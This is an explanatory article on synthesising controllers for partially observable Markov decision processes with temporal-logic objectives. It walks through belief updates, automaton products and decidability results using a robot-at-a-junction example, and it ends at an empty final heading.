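# Synthesising controllers for partially observed agents with temporal-logic tasks

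## What does it mean for an agent that cannot see everything to satisfy a temporal-logic task?

Controller synthesis automatically constructs a decision rule for an agent from a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions and an exact statement of what the agent has to achieve. Engineers usually model an agent that sees its surroundings only through noisy or incomplete sensors as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. When the task concerns the order and timing of events, they often write it in temporal logic, a family of languages that computer scientists took up in the 1970s to specify concurrent programs. The combined problem is to find a rule under which the agent's behaviour satisfies the formula, with certainty or with high enough probability, even though the agent may never find out whether it has succeeded.

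Sharan (2014), in *Formal Methods for Control Synthesis in Partially Observed Environments*, came to the problem through a two-armed robot that had to take a wheel off a fixed hub. The robot must pick up an impact driver, undo the nuts, put the driver down to free both hands and pull off the wheel, in that order. But its cameras and force sensors may not show whether the nuts are off.

### A robot at a junction

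For example, a robot stands at a junction from which two corridors lead to its goal. One of them, the left or the right with probability 0.5 each, contains a hazard, such as a chemical spill that the robot cannot feel as it drives through but that ruins its wheels over the following week. A sensor pointed down the left corridor reports "left is clear" with probability 0.9 if that corridor is clear and 0.2 if it is not.

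A labelled POMDP writes such a situation down with these parts:

- finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a probability distribution over the starting state;
- a transition function P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation function Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′;
- a labelling function L, which maps each state to the set of atomic propositions (plain true-or-false statements) that hold there.

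A state of the junction world records which corridor has the spill and where the robot is (junction, left corridor, right corridor or goal), so there are eight states. The robot can look, go left or go right. The two propositions are *goal*, which holds at the goal, and *hazard*, which holds when the robot is in the corridor with the spill.

The agent never receives the state, so it acts on its history of past actions and observations. A policy is a rule that maps each history to an action. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pure policies, which are deterministic, from mixed ones. Under a mixed policy, the agent draws one pure policy at random from a finite list before the run begins and follows it throughout.

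Histories grow without limit, so it helps to compress them. The belief b is the probability distribution over states that follows from the history, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief through the dynamics, the factor Z weights each resulting state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which brought this model from operations research into AI, explains that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, further details of the past would add no information about the present state. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions.

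At the junction, a "left is clear" report multiplies the odds that left is clear by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. From even odds, one report raises them to 4.5 to 1, a belief of about 0.82, and a second independent report raises them to 20.25 to 1, or about 0.95. A "not clear" report is somewhat more informative because it divides the odds by 8, so a single one leaves the robot 0.89 sure that the right corridor is the safe one. If the robot must be at least 0.9 sure of a corridor before it enters, it therefore needs two readings that agree.

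A robot that always takes exactly two readings before it moves reaches the goal unharmed with probability 0.885. The two readings disagree in a quarter of all runs, and the right corridor is then the better bet at only 0.64. If the robot takes a third reading whenever the first two disagree, and follows the majority, its probability of success rises to 0.934. Kaelbling and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tiger problem, where an agent must open one of two doors, a tiger waits behind one of them, and listening gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Under the best long-run policy, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they cut the accuracy to 65 per cent, the required lead grew to five. Such a policy needs only a small counter, so it is a finite-state controller, a policy that stores its history in a fixed, finite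 number of memory states.

This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. If a smudge on the lens corrupts both readings in the same way, the second adds little information. The modeller can handle this by including the condition of the lens in the state, but this increases the number of states.

### Writing the task as a formula

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a sequence of labels, called a word. A run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on produces the word L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on. Formulas combine atomic propositions using "not", "and" and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". "Next φ" holds at a step if φ holds one step later. "φ until ψ" holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

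Kalagarla and colleagues use a warehouse robot with three requirements, and each fits on one line:

- avoid hazardous areas: always ¬hazard;
- carry out the inspection: eventually inspected;
- recharge when the battery is low: always (low battery → eventually at charger).

In the third, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that wanders for an hour on a low battery and then recharges still satisfies it, provided the model allows this. A designer who wants the robot at the charger within two steps must specify this with "next".

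Standard LTL is interpreted over infinite words, which suits a patrol robot that never switches off. LTLf, which suits tasks that end, uses the same syntax but is interpreted over finite words. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that this changes what some formulas mean. "Next φ" is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step. "Always eventually φ" requires φ to hold infinitely often on an infinite run, but on a finite run it requires only that φ hold at the last step. "Eventually always φ" reduces to the same condition on finite runs. The table compares the two interpretations and includes Sharan's names for the patterns.

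| Pattern | Formula | On an infinite run | On a finite run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | always p | p at every step | p at every step |
| Reachability | eventually p | p at some step | p at some step before the run ends |
| Recurrence | always eventually p | p infinitely often | p at the last step |
| Persistence | eventually always p | p at every step from some point on | p at the last step |
| Response | always (p → eventually q) | q at or after every p | q at or after every p, before the run ends |

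The recharging rule is a response formula, so it is still meaningful on finite runs. However, if the battery falls low on the last step of a shift and the robot is not at the charger, the run violates the rule even if the charger is nearby.

Co-safe LTL lies between the two logics. Its formulas are interpreted over infinite runs, but every run that satisfies one has a good prefix, which Kupferman and Vardi define in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* as a finite word all of whose infinite continuations satisfy the formula. For a safety formula, every run that violates it has a bad prefix, which no continuation can extend into a satisfying run. For example, "eventually goal" is co-safe, while "always ¬hazard" is a safety formula, and no finite prefix is enough to show that the robot satisfies it.

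The junction task, "eventually goal and always ¬hazard", combines reachability with safety. It is not co-safe over infinite runs, because a robot that has reached the goal could still enter the spill later. If the designer cares only about what happens before the robot arrives, "¬hazard until goal" is the co-safe alternative, and it does not restrict what the robot does afterwards.

### From formula to automaton

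A policy-search algorithm can do little with a formula directly, so it needs a task automaton to track progress. This is a finite machine with states Q, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that maps the current automaton state and the current label set to the next automaton state. Every LTLf formula has such an automaton, which accepts exactly the finite words that satisfy the formula.

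The automaton for the junction task needs three states. It starts in *searching* and stays there while neither *goal* nor *hazard* holds. A label set with *goal* and without *hazard* moves it to *arrived*. Any label set with *hazard* moves it from *searching* or *arrived* to *failed*, which it never leaves. A finite run satisfies the task if the automaton is in *arrived* after reading the last label set.

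Small formulas tend to give small automata, but this is not guaranteed. Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a safety formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. They also show that, for the formulas people naturally write, the automaton only needs to recognise at least one bad prefix of every violating run, which makes it much easier to build.

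An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance has to depend on which automaton states recur forever. A Büchi condition requires the run to visit a chosen set of states infinitely often. For the junction automaton, that set is *arrived*. A co-Büchi condition allows only finitely many visits to a chosen set, which suits persistence tasks such as "eventually always p", where the set contains the states that the automaton enters when p fails. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises "eventually always p", so deterministic automata need more than Büchi conditions. A parity condition gives each automaton state a number and accepts a run if the highest number that recurs forever is even. It becomes a Büchi condition with 2 on the target states and 1 elsewhere, and a co-Büchi condition with 1 on the states to be visited only finitely often and 0 elsewhere. With enough numbers, deterministic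 parity automata can express every LTL formula.

Sharan uses an equivalent form, the Rabin condition, which is a list of pairs (Avoid, Repeat). A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits Avoid finitely often and Repeat infinitely often. Omega-regular objectives are those that finite automata can recognise on infinite words, including all LTL objectives. Their special cases differ in difficulty. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) treats reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi as special cases for which faster algorithms exist.

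### The product, and what the agent cannot see in it

The next step is to run world and automaton in parallel. The product POMDP has pairs (s, q) as its states, with s from the world and q from the automaton. Its actions and observations are those of the original POMDP. Kalagarla and colleagues give its transition function as follows:

P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

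So the world still moves at random, and the automaton follows deterministically. (Some methods for endless tasks use nondeterministic automata, whose choices become extra actions for the agent.) This formula reads the label of the state the agent is leaving, so the automaton runs one step behind the world, and Kalagarla and colleagues therefore check acceptance at time T + 1 for a run that ends at time T. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) starts with the automaton having already read the first label. The same runs succeed under both conventions, but mixing them would produce an off-by-one error.

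The product turns a statement about whole histories into a statement about its final state. If the agent receives a reward of 1 when the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, the expected reward under any policy equals the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. The simplest tasks don't need the product. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that a formula with a single "eventually" or "until" is already a reachability problem in the original state space.

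The junction world has 8 × 3 = 24 product states, of which the robot can reach 12. Suppose the robot hears "left is clear" twice and takes the left corridor to the goal. It knows that it is at the goal, but if the spill was on the left, the automaton is in *failed*, and no observation so far distinguishes that case from success. The robot's belief over the product assigns probability 0.95 to *arrived* and 0.05 to *failed*. Although the robot knows the automaton's rules, it cannot be sure of the automaton's state because the input labels depend on states that the robot cannot see.

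Papers differ on whether the agent can observe the automaton state, even though their product constructions look almost the same. Bouton and colleagues do not assume that labels are observable, so their agent keeps a joint belief over the world state and the automaton state. In the product of Kalagarla and colleagues, observations depend only on the world state, so they never reveal the automaton state directly. *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* (2023), by contrast, gives the policy the history of automaton states along with the observations, which makes sense only if the agent can track the automaton state during execution.

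Another option is to write the formula about the agent's beliefs instead of the true state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), propositions hold or fail at a belief, so an agent that can compute its belief always knows the automaton's current state. However, this changes the task. A robot can obey the rule "never enter a corridor that is less than 0.9 likely to be clear" and still drive through the spill, because a corridor that is probably clear may not be.

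### Four problems under one name

"Satisfy the formula" can mean several things once chance enters, and results about one version often fail for another.

The strictest version is almost-sure satisfaction, which requires a policy that succeeds with probability 1. No such policy exists at the junction. The sensor can give either report whichever corridor has the spill, so no finite number of readings rules out either case, and a robot that keeps reading forever never reaches the goal. A single reading from a perfect sensor would rule one case out. Zhou and colleagues explain that whether an agent can win almost surely under a Büchi objective depends only on the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. The answer is therefore the same for beliefs of 0.5 and 0.999 that left is clear. Sharan also lists a weaker counterpart, positive satisfaction, which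 requires only a probability above zero.

The second version is to find the policy with the highest satisfaction probability. The robot can reach a probability of 0.85 with at most one reading, 0.885 with two and 0.934 with three. With no limit on readings it can get arbitrarily close to 1, but no single policy attains 1. A best achievable probability of 1 therefore does not imply that some policy succeeds almost surely. Bouton and colleagues use approximation for this version because in general no algorithm can compute the maximum exactly.

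Kalagarla and colleagues pose a third version, which is to maximise expected reward subject to a satisfaction probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose each reading gives a reward of −1 and δ is 0.1. One policy that meets the constraint goes right immediately after a first "not clear". After a first "clear" it reads again, goes left if the second report agrees, and otherwise takes a third reading and follows the majority. It succeeds with probability 0.9095 and takes 1.675 readings on average, against 2.25 for the robot that always reads at least twice. However, it enters the right corridor on a belief of 0.89, and in one branch it enters the left corridor on a belief of 0.72. The constraint allows this because it limits the failure rate over all runs, so a robot that has had unlucky readings can have less than a 0.9 chance of success. A designer who wants at least 0.9 whatever the readings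 needs a constraint on beliefs.

Mixed policies are useful in this version. If the robot skips the third reading and goes right when the first two disagree, it succeeds with probability 0.885 and takes 1.55 readings on average. Neither this policy nor the more careful one succeeds with probability exactly 0.9, but the robot can achieve that by tossing a biased coin beforehand and using the more careful policy 61 per cent of the time. It then takes about 1.63 readings on average.

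In the fourth version, a second party, the principal, cares about the formula, while the agent cares about its own reward. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (2019) models the agent as maximising its expected total reward over a finite horizon, states the principal's objective in co-safe LTL, and looks for the smallest payments that maximise the probability of satisfying it. The agent in this model is a Markov decision process, so it sees the full state, and in the junction world it would know where the spill is. If the left corridor saves it 3 units of effort and the spill does not bother it, the principal has to offer more than 3 for the right corridor, but only when the spill is on the left. If the agent had only the noisy sensor, the principal would have a further problem, because an agent indifferent to the spill has no reason of its own to give up reward for a reading.

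### Why write a formula instead of a reward?

In principle, a hand-written reward function could replace the temporal-logic task, with a reward for arriving, a penalty for the spill and a small penalty for each sensor reading. Kalagarla and colleagues object that such functions are hard to write for complex tasks and that a mistake easily leads to unsafe behaviour. In the junction example, this can happen even when the penalties look reasonable. Suppose the robot collects the same reward for arriving by either corridor, and the designer sets the penalty for the spill at ten times the penalty for a reading. The best policy is then to read once and follow the result, which fails in 15 per cent of runs. If the spill penalty is twelve times the reading penalty, the best policy keeps reading after a first "clear", and the success probability rises above 0.9. Nobody could tell from the two penalties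 alone that the success probability crosses 0.9 between them. With a threshold on the satisfaction probability, the designer can write the 0.9 requirement directly into the specification.

Bouton and colleagues add that an expected reward of 37.2 is hard to interpret, whereas a person who has never seen the model can understand a 0.93 probability that the robot does what the formula requires. Formulas also work well for tasks that require memory. For "visit A, then B, and never C in between", the designer doesn't have to invent extra state to track progress, because the automaton supplies it.

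Some of the difficulty moves to the labelling function, though. The meaning of "always ¬hazard" depends on which states carry the label *hazard*. The designer must choose whether the label covers only contact with the spill or anywhere within two metres of it, and proving theorems about the formula won't reveal a bad choice. The formula can also leave out part of the task. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies "always ¬hazard", so omitting an "eventually" requirement is as serious a mistake as omitting a penalty from a reward function.

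A run also either satisfies the formula or violates it, with no degrees in between. Inspecting nine rooms out of ten counts the same as inspecting none, and driving one wheel through the edge of the spill counts the same as parking in it for an hour. Similarly, a satisfaction probability of 0.9 doesn't indicate how bad the failures are in the other tenth of runs. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore leave speed, fuel and smoothness of motion to the reward and use the formula for requirements that the robot either meets or breaks. How serious a violation is affects the problem only through δ, which the designer still has to choose by hand.

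## When can a computer find the best policy exactly?

A yes-or-no question about POMDPs is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every POMDP. Several basic questions about satisfaction are undecidable. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this for one of the simplest, which is whether some policy reaches a target with a probability above a given threshold when the number of steps has no limit. Particular cases, such as the junction, can still be solved, but every algorithm for the general question gives a wrong answer or runs forever on some inputs.

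### Why merely reaching a target is undecidable

The proof uses agents that observe nothing. If there is only one possible observation, a deterministic policy is a fixed list of actions, and the POMDP becomes a probabilistic automaton. This is a finite machine that reads a word letter by letter and moves at random, so it accepts each word with some probability. The letters correspond to the agent's actions. Let π be the row vector of starting probabilities, M(a) the matrix of transition probabilities for letter a, and f a column vector with 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. The word a₁a₂…aₘ then has acceptance probability

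π · M(a₁) · M(a₂) ⋯ M(aₘ) · f

The emptiness problem for a probabilistic finite automaton is to determine whether it accepts any word with probability above a threshold such as 0.5. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Rote (2024) credits the first proof of undecidability to Nasu and Honda (1969) and gives a readable version of a later proof by Condon and Lipton.

Condon and Lipton start from programs that have two counters and can only raise a counter by one, lower it by one, or test it for zero. Such programs can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can determine which of them halt. A halting run can be written as a word in which a counter value of five appears as five copies of a letter. A finite automaton can check that the word starts and ends properly and follows the program's rules, but it cannot compare the lengths of two arbitrarily long blocks of letters,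 because it can only count up to a fixed limit.

The automaton flips coins instead. For example, to check whether i = j in a string with i copies of *a* and j copies of *b*, it flips a red coin twice for each *a*, an orange coin twice for each *b*, and a blue coin and a green coin once for every letter. If i = j, all four coins get 2i flips, so each is equally likely to show only heads. If i and j differ, either red or orange gets fewer flips than blue and green, and is more likely to show only heads. The automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12, which detects small differences directly. For any difference that remains, the evidence for "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely to appear as the evidence for "same".

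Unbroken runs of heads are rare, so the word has to contain many copies of the same program execution. The automaton labels a copy correct if every comparison gives "same" and incorrect if every comparison gives "different". Otherwise, it moves on to the next copy. It accepts at the first copy labelled correct, unless it has already labelled ten copies incorrect. If the program halts, some word has an acceptance probability above 0.99. If the program never halts, the automaton rejects every word with probability at least 0.99. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would therefore determine which programs halt, which no algorithm can do.

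The gap between 0.99 and 0.01 also rules out approximation. Rote shows how to push the two values arbitrarily close to 1 and 0, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below one half, which is the error guaranteed by always answering 0.5. He also estimates that, for a program run of m steps, the word needs about 5 · 4^(m²) copies. For ten steps that is about 8 × 10⁶⁰, which gives some idea of why nobody can calculate in advance how long a plan might need to be.

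The problem is undecidable even for small models. Rote proves this for one fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 letters, where only the starting distribution varies. This is like a planner knowing the full dynamics of a small world but having no algorithm that can decide, for every initial belief, whether a good enough plan exists.

A computer can list all finite plans and calculate the success probability of each, so it will eventually find a policy that beats the threshold if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and there is no general rule for when to stop it.

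### What a deadline changes

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that a goal with no bound on plan length is an infinite-horizon problem, even though every successful run is finite. With a fixed horizon, there are only finitely many histories, and a computer can check them all. With three actions, two observations and four steps, a deterministic policy fixes one action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories, so there are 3¹⁵ policies, or about 14 million. A fifth step raises the number to about 6 × 10¹⁴.

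*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that computing the best value is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model. An algorithm can do better than listing policies by exploring the tree of histories one branch at a time, which needs only polynomial memory, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

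The exact question remains undecidable when rewards are discounted, meaning that each step of delay shrinks a reward by a constant factor. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, the 2003 journal version of the work by Madani and colleagues, covers this case too. A planner can still approximate the answer, because everything after some step is worth less than the permitted error, so it can cut the problem off there. A satisfaction probability has no such cut-off, because a run that reaches the goal after 10⁶⁰ steps still counts in full.

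### Questions about certainty

Some questions about whether a policy can satisfy a task with probability 1, or with probability above 0, are decidable even without a deadline. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) collects the known results. The table lists them for policies with unlimited memory, along with the result on approximation. EXPTIME-complete means that an algorithm can solve the problem in exponential time, but no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

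| Objective | Almost surely | With positive probability | With probability arbitrarily close to 1 | Approximate the best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Co-Büchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

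In August 2026, *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* still listed the same entries for parity in the last two columns, in its extension to models with uncertain probabilities. Safety is somewhat easier to decide than the objectives in the table. Its almost-sure, positive and arbitrarily-close questions are all EXPTIME-complete, but it is undecidable whether a policy can stay safe with at least a given probability.

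A computer can easily find a policy that reaches a target with positive probability. An agent that picks every action at random has some chance of following any possible path to the target, so the algorithm only has to check that such a path exists.

Almost-sure reachability needs a more involved algorithm, which starts with a list of all belief supports. An action is allowed at a support if every support it could lead to is still on the list. The algorithm deletes a support if no action is allowed there, or if some state in the support has no path to the target using allowed actions. It repeats this until the list stops changing. On the remaining supports, the agent picks at random among the allowed actions. Since there are finitely many supports, the agent always has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps, however often it has failed before,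 so it succeeds with probability 1. With small changes, the same procedure handles Büchi objectives, because the agent can start again after each visit to the target.

At the junction, the algorithm first deletes every support that contains a product state with the automaton in *failed*, since no path leads from there to success. The robot is then no longer allowed to enter either corridor while both locations of the spill are possible. It can only look, which never gets it to the goal, so the algorithm deletes the starting support as well. This confirms, without using the numbers 0.9 and 0.2, that no almost-sure policy exists.

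Those numbers can matter for other objectives. Asadi and colleagues discuss an agent that observes nothing and can either wait or commit. Each wait makes an unready agent ready with probability 0.5. Committing when ready scores a point and makes the agent unready again, but committing too early traps it forever. The task is to score infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective.

If the agent commits after n waits, it is trapped with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An agent that always waits ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being trapped in each round, so it is eventually trapped with probability 1. An agent that waits six times in the first round, seven in the second, and so on has about a 0.97 chance of never being trapped. Starting with longer waits brings this chance arbitrarily close to 1, but never to 1. The agent therefore has to count without limit to succeed with positive probability, and it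 can't recover the count from the belief support, which is the same after six waits as after sixty.

This example also explains the undecidable entry for positive Büchi. If an arbitrary probabilistic automaton replaces the waiting, so that committing is safe only in an accepting state, the agent can score forever with positive probability exactly when the automaton has "value 1", meaning that it has words with acceptance probability arbitrarily close to 1. Whether an automaton has value 1 is undecidable, and the difficulty remains even when the probabilities are left unspecified. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2017) proved that, given only the possible transitions, no algorithm can separate automata that have value 1 for every choice of probabilities from those that have it for none.

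Ever-smaller risks also make almost-sure co-Büchi objectives difficult. If the risks the agent takes add up to a finite total, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them lead to a bad visit, so a policy can keep taking risks forever and still win almost surely. The positive version of co-Büchi is simpler because the agent only needs some chance of being in a state from which it could avoid all further bad visits for certain. It can then act as if it were in that state.

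*Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (2009) draws the general consequence that verifying POMDPs against omega-regular properties is undecidable.

### Limiting the agent to finite memory

Real controllers have finite memory, so policies that need infinite memory are of little practical use. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore asked whether some finite-state controller, of any size, satisfies a parity objective almost surely. They proved that deciding this is EXPTIME-complete. Their algorithm runs in time 2^O(|S|·d) for |S| states and d priorities, and it constructs a controller if one exists. The same results hold for satisfying the objective with positive probability.

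A policy sometimes needs to remember more than the belief support, which is the set of states the agent could be in. In one example from the literature, six states X, X′, Y, Y′, Z and Z′ all look the same, and the agent must visit Y and Y′ only finitely often. After the first step, all six states remain possible forever, so a policy based on the support alone can only play *a* every time, *b* every time, or a fixed random mixture of the two. Each of these keeps returning to Y or Y′. If the agent instead alternates *a* and *b*, the run eventually stays in either X and X′ or Z and Z′. This takes only one bit of memory, and it works even though the agent never finds out which state it is in.

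The proof of decidability shows that controllers never need to be larger than a known bound. Take any winning controller, however large. Chatterjee and colleagues merge its memory states whenever they agree on three things:

- the belief support;
- the states from which the run has already settled into a set that it will never leave;
- the sets of priorities that could recur forever from each state.

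The merged controller picks uniformly among the actions that the original memory states would have played. It may therefore take a wider range of actions than the original controller, but the priorities that can recur forever stay the same. The merged controller has at most 2^(3·d·|S|) memory states. Trying every controller up to that size would take doubly exponential time, so the algorithm instead builds a larger POMDP in which the agent can see the memory record, and solves a safety problem and a reachability problem on it.

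The bound doesn't indicate how large a useful controller must be. For 12 states and two priorities, it is 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) memory states, but practical algorithms search for much smaller controllers.

Restricting the search to controllers with finite memory doesn't make it decidable whether a policy can meet a given probability threshold or succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The undecidability proofs use only finite sequences of actions, and a finite-memory controller can store any one of these. The problem becomes decidable if the designer fixes a small amount of memory in advance. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that deciding whether such a policy can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is then NP-complete.

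*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) found a similar split for long-run average rewards between 0 and 1. Deciding whether a policy can achieve an average of exactly 1 almost surely is EXPTIME-complete for finite-memory policies and undecidable when memory is unlimited. If the average only has to exceed some lower threshold, the question is undecidable even for finite-memory policies.

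### How belief supports can give the wrong answer

There are at most 2^|S| − 1 belief supports, so one can try planning on a fully observed model that has them as its states. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) call this model the belief-support MDP in *Revelations*. An action can lead from one support to another if some observation would produce that update, and all possible successors are equally likely. For a parity objective, each support also needs a priority, which they set to the highest priority among its states.

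Their counterexample has two states and a single observation. The system starts in q₀ and at each step may move to q₁, which it never leaves. State q₀ has priority 2 and q₁ has priority 1, so the task is to visit q₀ infinitely often. The system eventually moves to q₁ with probability 1, so the task fails. But the agent can never rule out q₀, so the support becomes {q₀, q₁} and stays that way. The highest priority in this support is 2, which is even, so the system counts as winning in the belief-support MDP.

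If the move has probability 0.5, the chance of still being in q₀ after 20 steps is less than one in a million, but the support remains the same. Giving q₀ priority 1 and q₁ priority 0 produces the opposite error, where the system wins almost surely but the belief-support MDP counts it as losing. Using the lowest priority in each support instead also leads to errors in both directions.

This is consistent with the algorithm for almost-sure Büchi objectives, which also works with supports but checks every state inside them. That algorithm finds that no path leads from q₁ back to q₀, so it deletes {q₀, q₁}. The belief-support MDP gives the whole support one priority, which loses this information. It is still safe to use in one direction for co-Büchi objectives, because Belly and colleagues prove that a win in the belief-support MDP implies that a winning policy exists. Planners can also use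 belief supports to certify lower bounds on the satisfaction probability.

### POMDPs that keep revealing the state

The counterexample works because the agent's uncertainty never clears up, so Belly and colleagues study POMDPs in which it does. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the belief support almost surely shrinks to a single state infinitely often. It is strongly revealing if every possible transition can come with an observation that only the new state can produce. Every strongly revealing POMDP is also weakly revealing. An algorithm can check the strong property in polynomial time by going through the transitions, whereas checking the weak one is EXPTIME-complete.

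For weakly revealing POMDPs, the belief-support MDP correctly decides whether a policy can almost surely satisfy a parity objective with priorities 0, 1 and 2. These objectives include Büchi and co-Büchi, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Each revelation lets the agent start again from a known state. Under a suitable policy, if a support recurs forever, so do all of its states, and the support can therefore be assigned the highest priority among them.

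With priorities 1, 2 and 3, the question is undecidable again. In Belly and colleagues' example, the agent returns to a known state in every round, and between returns it can repeat an action to become more confident that a gamble is safe. It wins by waiting for n favourable observations in a row before it gambles in round n, which leaves a risk of 2⁻ⁿ. No finite-memory policy wins, and analysing the belief-support MDP leads to the wrong conclusion that the agent cannot win.

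Under strong revelation, a change to the safe state can come with an unmistakable signal, so the agent can wait for that signal instead of building up confidence. All parity objectives are then EXPTIME-complete, and the belief-support MDP gives the right answer. This holds only with a single decision-maker. In strongly revealing games, where a second player works against the agent, even co-Büchi objectives are undecidable.

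Belly and colleagues tried their algorithm on a strongly revealing version of the tiger problem. Listening gives a correct hint with probability 0.80, a wrong hint with probability 0.15 and a certain answer with probability 0.05. They also trained three standard deep reinforcement-learning methods, A2C, DQN and PPO, with the current belief support as input and a reward of 100 for a good event and −1 for a bad one. In 500 simulations of 500 steps each, they measured how long the latest bad event had gone without a good event to make up for it. None of the trained policies matched the exact policy.

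This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. The plotted policies were trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, although Belly and colleagues report moderate effort on tuning. The task is also simple once the agent has the belief support, because the agent only has to listen until the answer is certain and then open the other door. This takes 20 listens on average. Two matching hints make an agent about 97 per cent sure, so a designer who can accept some failures would want a faster policy than the almost-sure one.

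### Approximating the best probability

Asadi and colleagues extended these results from certainty to probability. Their theorems cover only strongly revealing POMDPs, which they call "revealing". They prove that an optimal policy always exists for parity objectives in these POMDPs, so an agent that can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 can also achieve 1. Deciding whether it can get arbitrarily close is therefore the same problem as deciding whether it can achieve 1, and this problem is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can also approximate the best satisfaction probability to any given accuracy in exponential time.

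The method first finds each state from which the agent could satisfy the objective with probability 1 if it knew it was in that state. It then replaces the endless task with one that the agent can finish, which is to reach one of these states and know that it is there. The best probability of doing this equals the best probability of satisfying the original objective.

The next step is to show that a finite horizon is long enough. An action is "reliable" if it doesn't lower the best achievable probability. An agent that picks at random among reliable actions will, within |S| + 2 steps, know that it has either succeeded or lost all chance of success, with probability at least

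q = p² · (p / |A|)^|S|

Here p is the smallest non-zero probability in the model and |A| is the number of actions. After enough blocks of |S| + 2 steps, the probability that the outcome is still undecided falls below the permitted error. The algorithm then places a fine grid over the possible beliefs and works backwards from the horizon, rounding each belief to the nearest grid point at each step.

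For the revealing tiger problem, with four states, three actions and p = 0.05, q is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. An error of 0.01 then requires a horizon of roughly 140 billion steps, although the agent usually knows the answer after a few dozen. The theorem settles the problem's complexity, but the algorithm is impractical with these constants, and Asadi and colleagues leave its practical use to future work.

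### How many real systems are revealing?

Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is common in practice, but they do not survey real systems. Their main example is a system that keeps resetting at random, where the agent can observe each reset. A machine that restarts in a known state would be weakly revealing if the restarts never stop.

The strong version is restrictive because a revealing observation must be impossible in every other state. A sensor with a false-alarm rate of one in a million doesn't qualify, and neither does the junction sensor. Whether a model is revealing can therefore depend on whether the modeller rounded a tiny error probability to zero. Chatterjee and colleagues rightly note that answers about probability 1 are robust to errors in the transition probabilities, but only if the same transitions remain possible.

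For a temporal-logic task, the product POMDP must be revealing as well as the world. Suppose a spill moves around a warehouse, and every so often the robot learns exactly its own position and the spill's. If the robot may have touched the spill between two such moments, it can't tell from the present positions whether the automaton is in *failed*. The world can therefore be strongly revealing while the product is not even weakly revealing. A wheel inspection that sometimes showed for certain whether the robot had touched the spill would fix this.

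Some problems that are not revealing are decidable for other reasons. Belly and colleagues mention multi-environment MDPs, where the agent sees its state but doesn't know which of several fixed sets of transition probabilities applies. The junction can be rewritten in this form because the spill never moves and learning the outcome after entering a corridor would be too late to help.

The results also provide a one-sided test for any POMDP, which adds a small chance that each move reveals the new state. The agent can ignore the extra information, so if it has no almost-sure policy in the modified model, it has none in the original. Belly and colleagues recommend first trying the version in which the agent sees everything, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and then the revealing version. If an almost-sure policy exists in either version, the original may still have none. For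 example, the junction robot can win almost surely in both versions by waiting until it knows where the spill is, but it cannot do so with its real sensor.

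## How can an agent maximise reward and still finish a finite task reliably?

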